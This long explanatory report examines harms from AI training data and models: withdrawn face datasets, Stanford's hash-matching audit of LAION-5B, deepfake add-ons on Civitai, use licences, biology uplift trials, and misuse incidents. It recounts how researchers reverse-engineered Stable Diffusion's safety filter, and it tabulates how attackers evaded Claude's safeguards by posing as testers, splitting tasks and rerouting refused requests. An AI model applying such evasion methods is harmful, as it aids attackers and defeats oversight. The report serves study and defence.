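Microsoft researchers introduced MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to train face recognition. It had about 10 million images of people described as celebrities, though many were fairly ordinary people. DukeMTMC, from the same year, was video of people on Duke University's campus, meant for testing systems that follow a person from camera to camera. Its creators filmed the video themselves, but after release it had the same problems as scraped data. Investigators found that companies tied to mass surveillance were using both datasets and that the people in them had not consented. Both were taken offline in April 2019.

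MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were withdrawn without any request that people stop using the data. Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's ethics rules, but the dataset's website simply disappeared. By contrast, when the creators of Tiny Images withdrew their collection, which critics had faulted for offensive labels and lack of consent, they asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

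Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, traced what happened to the first two datasets. They listed *derivatives*, meaning datasets and models that others had made from the originals, and used Semantic Scholar, a search service, to find papers citing the originals or their most-cited derivatives. They sampled about 20% of these papers, spread over the years of publication, and one of them read each sampled paper to see which data it used. Including papers for a third face dataset, which is still available, the study covered 946 papers.

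| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers sampled | 276 | 275 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| – of the original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| – of derived datasets | 17 | 72 |
| – of models trained on it | 26 | 0 |
| Derived datasets identified | 8 | 7 |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |

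Scaling up from the sample gives about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in the year after withdrawal. Some of these papers may have been under way before April 2019, so the figures don't measure how many researchers ignored the withdrawals. But they also leave out derivatives that weren't on Peng and colleagues' list and any use outside published research.

Of the 73 continued uses, 63 involved a cropped derivative of DukeMTMC, made for recognising the same person in different footage, which its host had never withdrawn. A creator who wants to end a dataset's use therefore has to contact everyone who built on it, which is hard when nobody keeps a list. Clearer notices might help, but the study did not trace Tiny Images, so it can't show whether that dataset's more explicit request worked better.

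The licences did little to limit use. The MS-Celeb-1M licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited users from passing on the data or derivatives. Of 21 code repositories offering models trained on the dataset, only three kept the non-commercial restriction. After the withdrawal, the licence was available only in a web archive.

### How Stanford audited LAION-5B

By 2021 LAION's lead engineer had acknowledged in a public chat that some links to child sexual abuse images might have got past its filters. Checking was difficult because US law forbids most researchers to look for such images or view them. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found a way to check without opening any of the images.

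The audit relied on *hash matching*. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy, while a perceptual hash can still match after someone resizes or compresses the image. Thiel's team took links that LAION's classifier had marked as probably unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA. This Microsoft service fetches each image and compares its perceptual hash with the list. The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally view such images and confirmed the matches where possible.

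Hash lists cover only images that somebody has already reported, so the team also used the numerical descriptions of images in the dataset to find entries similar to the confirmed ones. In one segment, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 matches led to 2,773 further results. The team ran these through PhotoDNA as well, then checked those without a match with a classifier built to recognise new abuse images. It also compared cryptographic hashes in LAION's own files with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

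According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the audit found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The validated images make up about one in 5.8 million entries, but Thiel concluded that anyone who had downloaded the full set, even in late 2023, had thousands of illegal images. The audit's count is too low because the team couldn't check dead links or recognise every new image. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he found.

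LAION took the dataset down on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It later complained that it had heard about the findings from the press with a day's notice, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Gizmodo reports that LAION had an embargoed copy of the report when it acted. The complaint is reasonable, because coordinated disclosure works well when the recipient can remove the danger within hours. But private reports had not always brought quick action. According to a longer copy of the 404 Media article in the AI Incident Database, a report about one suspicious entry, sent to the hosting site Hugging Face in August 2022, got no answer for seven months.

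### Removing links without publishing a list of them

LAION couldn't simply delete the links to abuse images and post the rest, because anyone with the old version could have compared the two and obtained a list of those links. Thiel came to doubt that removing links was enough, and wanted the datasets either abandoned or substantially rebuilt.

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 and described the process in *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024). The Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation supplied about 16 million hashes of known images and links, and Thiel supplied about 3,000 more. LAION had hashed the images in its dataset in early 2023 to guard against people replacing the picture behind a link, so it could compare the lists without opening any images or links. It removed 2,236 matching links.

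To hide the matching entries, LAION also removed about 65 million others with high "unsafe" scores and suspicious captions. Only about one in 29,000 of the deleted entries is a match, so comparing the two versions is a much less useful way to find the matches. A second, stricter version leaves out 176 million entries, including most sexual content. LAION also deleted links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing children's private information.

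LAION's figure of 2,236 is an upper bound on working links among the matches, since many were probably dead. But it leaves out any abuse image that was not on the lists, and the exact hashes LAION used would miss a resized copy of one that was. LAION therefore goes too far when it calls the figure a strict upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands of links. Re-LAION-5B is free of the links LAION could match as of July 2024, which is a real improvement but does not guarantee that no links to abuse images remain.

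### Old copies and trained models

The Stanford Internet Observatory notes that an open dataset is hard to clean or stop distributing when no central authority holds the data. LAION asked everyone with the old version to delete it or remove all the entries missing from the new one. It did not report how many did.

Smaller sets taken from LAION-5B raised the same problem. On Hugging Face, the user mattmdjaga asked in *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?* whether a subset still online had been checked for abuse images. A LAION member believed that a general filter for sexual content had been applied but did not believe LAION had all the necessary hashes, so users could not tell whether the subset contained abuse images.

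Models trained on the old data also remained in use. Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained partly on LAION-5B, disappeared from its developer's Hugging Face page in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). But a case study published by Partnership on AI that November found that offenders still favoured models based on it. Thiel thought that most of the harm came from the models. Cleaning a dataset protects the victims in the pictures and future users of the data, but it does not change models already trained on the original version.

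### Safeguards at release and afterwards

Hash matching before release is the most effective current safeguard against known abuse images. Thiel said LAION could have caught every known image while compiling the dataset if it had worked with a child safety organisation instead of relying on keywords and its own classifier. Hash matching would also give authors a better answer to the NeurIPS checklist question about how they avoided releasing unsafe images. It can't find résumés or medical records, because nobody keeps lists of those to match against.

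LAION added gated access for Re-LAION-5B on Hugging Face. Users have to state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research. This could give LAION a list of people to warn if a problem turns up later, but it can't stop someone from passing on a copy.

A *data-use agreement* sets out what a recipient may do with a dataset. Such terms work poorly when they conflict with the licence. LAION strongly advises against industrial use of Re-LAION-5B but released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. CommonPool's curators intended it for academic research but chose a licence that allows companies to use it. Peng and colleagues recommend stating whether restrictions apply to models trained on the data, requiring permission for unusual derivatives, and deciding access case by case when the data are risky.

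Documentation can warn users about a dataset's problems but does not remove them. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposed a standard set of questions for dataset creators to answer, acknowledges that creators can't anticipate every misuse. CommonPool's datasheet said that sensitive data was "highly likely" to be present, and people still downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. Version numbers and permanent identifiers would at least show which data a paper used. None of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues checked had a permanent identifier, so a reviewer would struggle to enforce a withdrawal.

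Removal requests put the work on the person harmed. Hugging Face offers a tool for finding and removing one's information from CommonPool, but people must first suspect that they are in the dataset. Even a successful request doesn't remove their information from copies already downloaded. Dataset creators can also respond with hostility. When a German photographer asked LAION to exclude his pictures in 2023, LAION billed him $979 for what it considered an unjustified copyright claim.

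### Abuse images in a dataset built for moderation

NudeNet is a dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build software that detects nudity. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 images in it known or suspected to show child sexual abuse or other harmful treatment of minors. More than 120 showed victims the centre could identify or already knew about. The centre had not searched for abuse images that were new to it.

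Unlike LAION-5B, NudeNet contained the images themselves, so deleting a picture from its original website did not remove it from the dataset. NudeNet had been available on a file-sharing site for academics since June 2019, and the identified images were removed only after the centre sent a removal notice. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. In a review of 50 of them, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. Ethics boards could have asked where the data came from, as the centre now recommends, but many of these projects were probably never submitted to one.

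The discovery began when a developer, Mark Russo, uploaded the dataset to his Google Drive without knowing what it contained. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Google suspended his accounts. His report to a child safety organisation led to the dataset's removal, but he was still locked out for months. Other people who find such material may reasonably decide to delete it without reporting it.

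### Whether restricting data prevents audits

Thiel could audit LAION-5B only because it was public; outsiders can't audit the data behind ChatGPT. He suspected that other image generators had similar problems to varying degrees. LAION argues that openness is the safest policy because anyone can inspect a dataset and help improve it.

Making the datasets public did not lead to quick discovery of the abuse images, though. LAION-5B was public for more than a year before the Stanford report, and NudeNet was public for about six years before the images in it were found. Most people who downloaded the datasets had neither the legal right to look for abuse images nor access to the hash lists. For known abuse images, a private check before release would be faster and safer. Developers of closed models could also run this check by sending hashes of their training images to a child protection organisation,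 without revealing the images.

The case for openness is stronger for problems that nobody has thought to look for. Hong and colleagues could search CommonPool for résumés, and critics of Tiny Images could read its labels, without the curators' permission. Curators who control access can refuse their critics. Withdrawing a dataset completely also removes evidence about models still in use, which is why Thiel wanted some researchers to keep access to LAION-5B. An independent archive could hold withdrawn datasets and decide who may study them, with a child protection organisation handling any illegal images.

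Thiel also wanted the public to be able to audit the training data of closed models. He noted that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had better safeguards but that some came with less information about their training data. If only public datasets face scrutiny, developers can avoid it by keeping their datasets private.

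## Image generators and use licences: observation of what users do

In 2022, OpenAI and Stability AI took opposite approaches to releasing image generators of comparable quality. OpenAI hosted DALL-E 2 on its own servers, admitted people from a waiting list and filtered what they could make. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion with a safety filter that users could remove and a licence that prohibited certain uses. People have since shared tens of thousands of altered open-weight generators on public websites, where researchers can count them.

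### Stable Diffusion's filter

Researchers got access to Stable Diffusion before the public did. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reports that the researchers' version had no safety filter until three days before the public release, so outsiders had little time to test the filter.

The filter checked finished images. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. The filter compared the image's list v with 17 stored lists c₁ to c₁₇, one for each forbidden concept, and blacked out the image if, for any concept i,

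similarity(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ

where tᵢ is the threshold for that concept. Three further concepts, all depictions of children, made the filter stricter. If an image resembled one of them, all 17 thresholds fell.

The developers published the filter's 17 blocked concepts as numbers, without the words behind them, to spare users from explicit terms. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the concepts exactly by trying likely words, and came very close on the other two. All 17 were sexual, so the filter ignored violence, even against children, and did not block realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited on DALL-E. Some sexual images also got through. Yet the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts to show Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and none when the team replaced his name with Joe Biden's or Penelope Cruz's.

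Rando and colleagues want developers to document their filters openly. The worry that documentation helps people evade a filter made little sense for Stable Diffusion, because anyone who wanted the blocked images could switch the filter off. The filter could help only people who wanted it, such as the maker of an app for children, and they needed to know that it did not block gore. The worry is reasonable for a hosted model, and OpenAI also kept the details of DALL-E's filter to itself.

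### Counting models of real people

Both generators are now obsolete, but altering open-weight ones has become more common. Most people do this with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file. According to online guides, training an add-on for one person's face takes as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

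Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted such models on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image generators. They found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

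The team read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight generator, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were for making images of a real person, and 96% of those targeted women. Flux came out in August 2024, and by that December 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai in the sample depicted real people.

These are counts of tools, and they don't show how many people used them or for what. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy", while well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). The explicit tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai banned sexual images of real people and uploaders had a reason to be discreet. The ban covered images on the site, though, and not models that could produce them on somebody's own computer. The count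 also leaves out everything people made and shared privately. (Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which makes closed image generators, but the data come from public pages that others could check.)

Civitai also let users offer small payments for content they wanted. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 of these requests, posted from October 2023 to January 2025. They identified 323 requests for images or models of real people, 289 of them women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual. Some of the other 299 may still have led to sexual content, because add-ons were the most common type of request on the site, and a buyer who gets an add-on through a harmless-looking request can use it for anything.

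### What websites and payment companies did

Civitai banned paid requests for depictions of real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that users kept posting such requests. Ten of the 24 openly sexual requests lacked the site's standard notice that only non-sexual images of real people were allowed.

Civitai acted more strongly when its income was at risk. In spring 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the site stopped people earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). It still lost its card processor, and card payments ended on May 23 (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). Civitai then banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the ban to the processors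 and to new rules in the United States and Europe. In July a competitor, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models for the same financial reason (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

Lawmakers have mostly targeted the images themselves. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Britain's Online Safety Act prohibits sharing such images. Hawkins and colleagues noted that few rules covered the models used to make such images.

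404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's written rules were already stricter than Civitai's had been, since they prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, but Hugging Face enforced them poorly.

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) tracked copies of models across eight sites up to May 2026. Civitai tightened its content rules on April 23, 2025, and the next day a large batch of its models appeared on CivArchive, a site that links to model files stored elsewhere and publishes no content rules. About 12% of the models that Wang and colleagues identified were still available after their original site had banned them.

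| Study | Items counted | How the team found them | Number involving real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Models on Civitai, to December 2024 | Uploaders' "Celebrity" tag | 34,439 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Paid requests on Civitai, October 2023 to January 2025 | All public requests, sorted by people and AI | 323 of 4,847 |
| Wang and colleagues | Models for prohibited uses on eight sites, to May 2026 | 99 search terms, then an AI classifier | 935 of 23,947 |

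The table's figures of 34,439 and 935 models do not show a fall. Wang and colleagues searched for words taken from the sites' rules, so they could easily have missed a model whose page gave only an actress's name. Their larger total of 23,947 models also covers far more than deepfakes, since more than a third infringed intellectual property, for instance by drawing characters owned by others.

Nobody has repeated the 2024 count with the same method, so it is unknown whether the number of such models has fallen. The bans probably made them harder for casual users to find. People who had already downloaded a model kept it. The 5,000 reposted models are about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai.

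### Grok

Hosting an image generator doesn't prevent people from making sexualised images of real people if the developer sets weak limits. In early 2026, people made such images with Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot, without needing an add-on, graphics card or technical skill. xAI could have blocked these requests because it hosted the model, so the abuse reflects how the company used that control.

Hosted services also depend on other companies that can put pressure on them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an NBC News report on a letter saying that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over the deepfakes. Apple had this leverage because xAI wanted to keep its app in the store, just as Civitai wanted to keep taking card payments. Companies can't apply the same pressure to someone running a downloaded model at home, who doesn't need an app store listing or a way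 to take card payments.

### How a use licence works

Stability AI's remaining safeguard was the licence. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) explain how such licences are meant to work. An owner of intellectual property can let others use it on conditions, as open-source software licences do, and a use licence adds conditions on users' behaviour. Several members of the team belong to the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) initiative, which promotes these licences.

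The sample licence lists banned uses, such as imitating someone's likeness to damage their reputation. Anyone who passes the software on has to include the full licence, so that the bans also apply to the next user. If a user breaks the terms, the owner can end the licence, demand the return or destruction of all copies, and post a notice of the violation on its website for a year. The owner can also sue for breach of contract or infringement.

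Some restrictions are specific. For a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States, Contractor and colleagues suggest banning forecasts for anywhere else. Others are hard to apply, such as a ban on spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", because few people think their own writing fits that description.

The licences for BLOOM and Stable Diffusion belong to the RAIL family. The Stable Diffusion 2 licence forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", which would cover many sexual deepfakes.

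Many later developers of open-weight models decided against use restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found RAIL licences on 12.1% of models and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5%. Prominent model families without use restrictions include Mistral's models, IBM's Granite, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi. Meta's Llama has its own licence and a separate policy on prohibited uses. Developers have also added, dropped and reworded clauses, so a company that builds on several models may have to comply with different lists of restrictions. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) argues for standard wording because the variety confuses users and could weaken the licences' effect.

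### Whether the terms reach the next user

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well people meet the duty to pass on licence terms. They collected licence information for 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face. They then took the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python programs that used them. They counted a program only if its code ran the model, not if it just mentioned the model's name in a comment.

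The team could classify both licences for 362,424 links between a model and a software project. By the team's rules, 128,568 of these links (35.5%) broke the terms of the model's licence. In 85% of the violations, the model had a machine-learning licence, the category that includes RAIL, and the project's licence omitted its restrictions. Only 0.4% of projects using models with machine-learning licences kept a licence of the same kind. For models with non-commercial terms, the figure was 6.7%.

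The 35.5% depends heavily on the definition of a violation. Under two existing sets of compatibility rules, the same links had violation rates of 1.1% and 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the older rules were written for ordinary software and don't account for use restrictions, which is a good reason to prefer theirs. But many programs may download the model from Hugging Face when they run, rather than include a copy. Counting links can't show whether the law requires the developer of such a program to repeat the model's terms.

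The 0.4% figure is more informative because it doesn't depend on which set of compatibility rules is right. Someone who finds a model through a GitHub project will seldom learn from the project's own licence that certain uses are forbidden. Such users don't necessarily misuse the model, and most of these projects may be harmless, but the restrictions can't influence people who never see them. The problem is partly carelessness, since the team's software could suggest a compatible licence for 86% of the violations.

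### Whether a court would enforce them

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that the terms would be enforceable in an American court, even against users who have read them. A copyright licence has force because copying the work without permission would be illegal. Model weights are numbers produced by an automated process and may count as purely functional, in which case copyright wouldn't protect them. Under current US law, a model's outputs probably have no copyright either, because they have no human author. Without copyright, a user doesn't need the licence and loses nothing when the developer cancels it.

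The developer could argue instead that the user broke a contract, but that claim could also fail. Some US courts hold that federal copyright law overrides contracts that forbid copying uncopyrightable material, though others disagree. In addition, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who downloads an altered copy from a stranger may not have agreed to one.

Anti-hacking law is unlikely to help. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that people who may lawfully use a computer system aren't hacking just because they use it in a forbidden way. Henderson and Lemley conclude that removing a filter from a lawfully downloaded model wouldn't count as hacking either.

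Some licence terms may be enforceable. Narrow bans on harmful uses are more likely to be upheld than bans on building a competing model, and some courts are more willing to enforce such contracts than others. But nobody knew which terms would hold up, because by late 2024 no developer had gone to court for damages or an injunction. Developers had suspended some accounts, but people were openly using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent. Legal costs can't fully explain the lack of lawsuits from companies of this size. Many of them train on material copied from other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, so winning a case could strengthen the claims against them.

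In the best-known lawsuit over such images, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open-weight models to make them. The suit, filed in August 2024 under California's law on unfair business practices, doesn't depend on whether anyone owns the weights.

Some uploaders of prohibited models use a substitute for a licence to discourage copying. Wang and colleagues describe four uploaders who put 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of 12 models. If someone copied the page to a strictly moderated site, the site's automatic checks might delete the copy.

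### What licences can do without a court

Supporters of use licences can reply that the licences have most of their effect before any lawsuit. Contractor and colleagues point out that companies have lawyers review the licence of any software they adopt, and would rather avoid a forbidden use than risk an expensive case. Henderson and Lemley accept that the terms may persuade corporate users. They also cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel bound by contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them. This is the best argument for use licences, and the GitHub figures don't refute it, because many of those projects probably never went through a legal review. But nobody seems to have measured how often companies drop harmful plans because of a licence.

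Another reply is that a licence gives a website grounds to remove a model without going to court. A site with no rule of its own against a harmful use could cite the original developer's terms. In the cases above, however, Civitai and Tensor.Art changed their rules because of payment companies, years after the Stable Diffusion licence took effect. Terms of use have a clearer function for hosted models, since they set out in advance what will get a customer's account closed.

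Licences also state what a developer considers unacceptable, which may shape norms among researchers. But conscientious people take the terms most seriously. Llama 3.2's licence forbids users to circumvent the model's safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research, so it could deter a university team from testing the model but do little to stop someone making deepfakes at home.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. California's AI Transparency Act partly relies on licences instead. Developers must be able to mark their systems' output as AI-generated, and anyone who licenses such a system to others must require them by contract to keep that ability. A developer that learns a licensee has removed it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revoking the licence for an open-weight generator doesn't disable the copy on the user's computer. But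 the Act also requires the licensee to stop using the system, so the state may have something to enforce even if the licence turns out to be worthless.

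## Trials and incident reports: what access adds for an attacker

Unlike someone making a deepfake, someone planning a cyberattack or making a weapon still has a lot to do after a model answers, so a safeguard protects people only if the answer would have helped the attacker succeed. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack, and 5% would succeed with a search engine but 7% with a model. The model's uplift is 20 extra successes, and a safeguard that removes 90% of that uplift prevents 18 of them. If the model added nothing, the same safeguard would prevent no attacks but still inconvenience honest users.

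Researchers measure uplift by randomly dividing volunteers into two groups, giving only one group the model, and setting both the same task. Random assignment makes it likely that a large difference in results comes from the model. Asking volunteers to build a weapon would be unethical, so researchers use a substitute task that needs similar skills.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The participants worked in the lab four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use models from Anthropic,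 Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the other 76.

The five tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

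The main measure was how many people completed the three middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the result is compatible with any effect between cutting the success rate to a quarter and multiplying it by 2.6.

Other results favoured the models slightly. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When the team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the team added an analysis that pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to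 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The trial was too small for the success rates observed. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, and calculated afterwards that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

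The result still led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, according to a post by one of the trial's co-authors, published by METR (2026). They had overestimated both what novices could do without a model and how much a model would add. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. The forecast in the trial paper was that 27% of people with models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks.

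### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The result may have been weak because laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people acquire by practice. If so, better models might not help novices much more. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tested this explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by going through the chat logs and laboratory notebooks.

They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces on a computer. In the original count, 56 people in the model group had requested the correct pieces and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that the difficulty was in the lab work. But many had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people used pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

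Much of the failure therefore came before the hands-on work, when the models often gave wrong advice. The other 17 people made a workable choice and still failed, and some of those who chose wrongly would probably have failed at the hands-on work too. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes. This is good evidence that the 2025 result underestimates how much newer models help, but it doesn't measure how much they help.

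### Trials on a computer

Novices gained much more from models when the whole task was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people up to 13 hours to work on problems from eight sets relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where the two groups were compared. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide.

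The two trials are compatible. Zhang and colleagues measured whether people found correct answers, while participants in the laboratory trial had to turn answers into working samples. Anyone designing a safeguard from the first result alone would probably overestimate the immediate danger from novices.

Amazon tested a task between these two, writing a plan for an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited people with limited scientific training and had experts grade their plans without knowing who had used a model. Some plans written with a model contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the team confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons.

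One group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. No group revised without it, so any improvement on the second day includes any gain from the extra time alone. Comparing people who started with the model to those who started without it avoids this problem. Most of the team worked at Amazon, which develops its own models, but the study set out its criteria in a form that other companies could use.

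Developers often test a model's hacking ability by giving it a task to complete alone. *Beyond Automation* (2026) is an exception, as it is about how models change the work of human penetration testers. Tests without a human user are more informative in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model can run code and attack a computer itself. But they don't measure uplift directly, since a skilled criminal might have completed the same task without the model.

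### What attackers have done

Trials can't show whether real attackers use models, or what they do when a model refuses. Developers of hosted models have some evidence on this because they can examine customers' requests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The table also includes interviews that Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted with former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram.

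| Case | Model | How users got past safeguards | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked espionage | Claude, hosted | Posed as security testers and split the attack into innocent-looking tasks | Sustained activity triggered detection |
| Extortion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude, hosted | One used a stolen access key for about three weeks | Anthropic's investigators |
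| Rocket and missile software in Yemen | Claude, hosted | Hid its purpose and split the work across sessions, though filters blocked many requests | Anthropic's investigators |
| Platform for virologists in unsupported countries | Claude and a competitor's model | Hid users' locations and sent refused requests to the competitor | A filter blocked a grant application |
| Boko Haram | Several mainstream chatbots | Learned jailbreaking from foreign trainers | Interviews with former members |

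The Chinese group attacked about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose targets and approved the main steps. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, so Claude mainly saved them labour. Claude also produced false results, such as login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

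Anthropic argues that the criminal and espionage cases of 2026 would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In one case, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used AI agents for nearly all of the work of breaching one software supplier and taking data from roughly 200 organisations. This is plausibly uplift, but the investigators had no comparison group, and such gangs stole data on a large scale before they had AI.

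The virology platform shows how one operator responded to refusals, which tests of filters do not measure. The operator built a system to send refused requests elsewhere. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. In another case, filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited a bird flu researcher to two of its weakest, which the company judged gave mainly clerical help. Safeguards therefore reduced the help these people got from Anthropic but did not stop their work. Anthropic did not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, so these are cases of evasion and worrying research, not known weapons programmes.

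Juelich's study drew on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the chatbots they used. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that foreign operatives ran repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, one of them for about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. ASIS International reports that factions had teams of five to 20 people questioning the models. According to ADF Magazine, Juelich concluded that AI had helped with attack planning, weapons repairs and explosive devices, and that users had got past some safeguards.

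The interviews are strong evidence that the group used chatbots, since members of rival factions described training through different contacts. They are weaker evidence of uplift, because former members may not know whether a device worked because of a chatbot or an experienced bomb-maker, and the group was making bombs long before it had ChatGPT or Grok. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some former members were willing to use chemical or biological weapons, but this doesn't show that they were able to.

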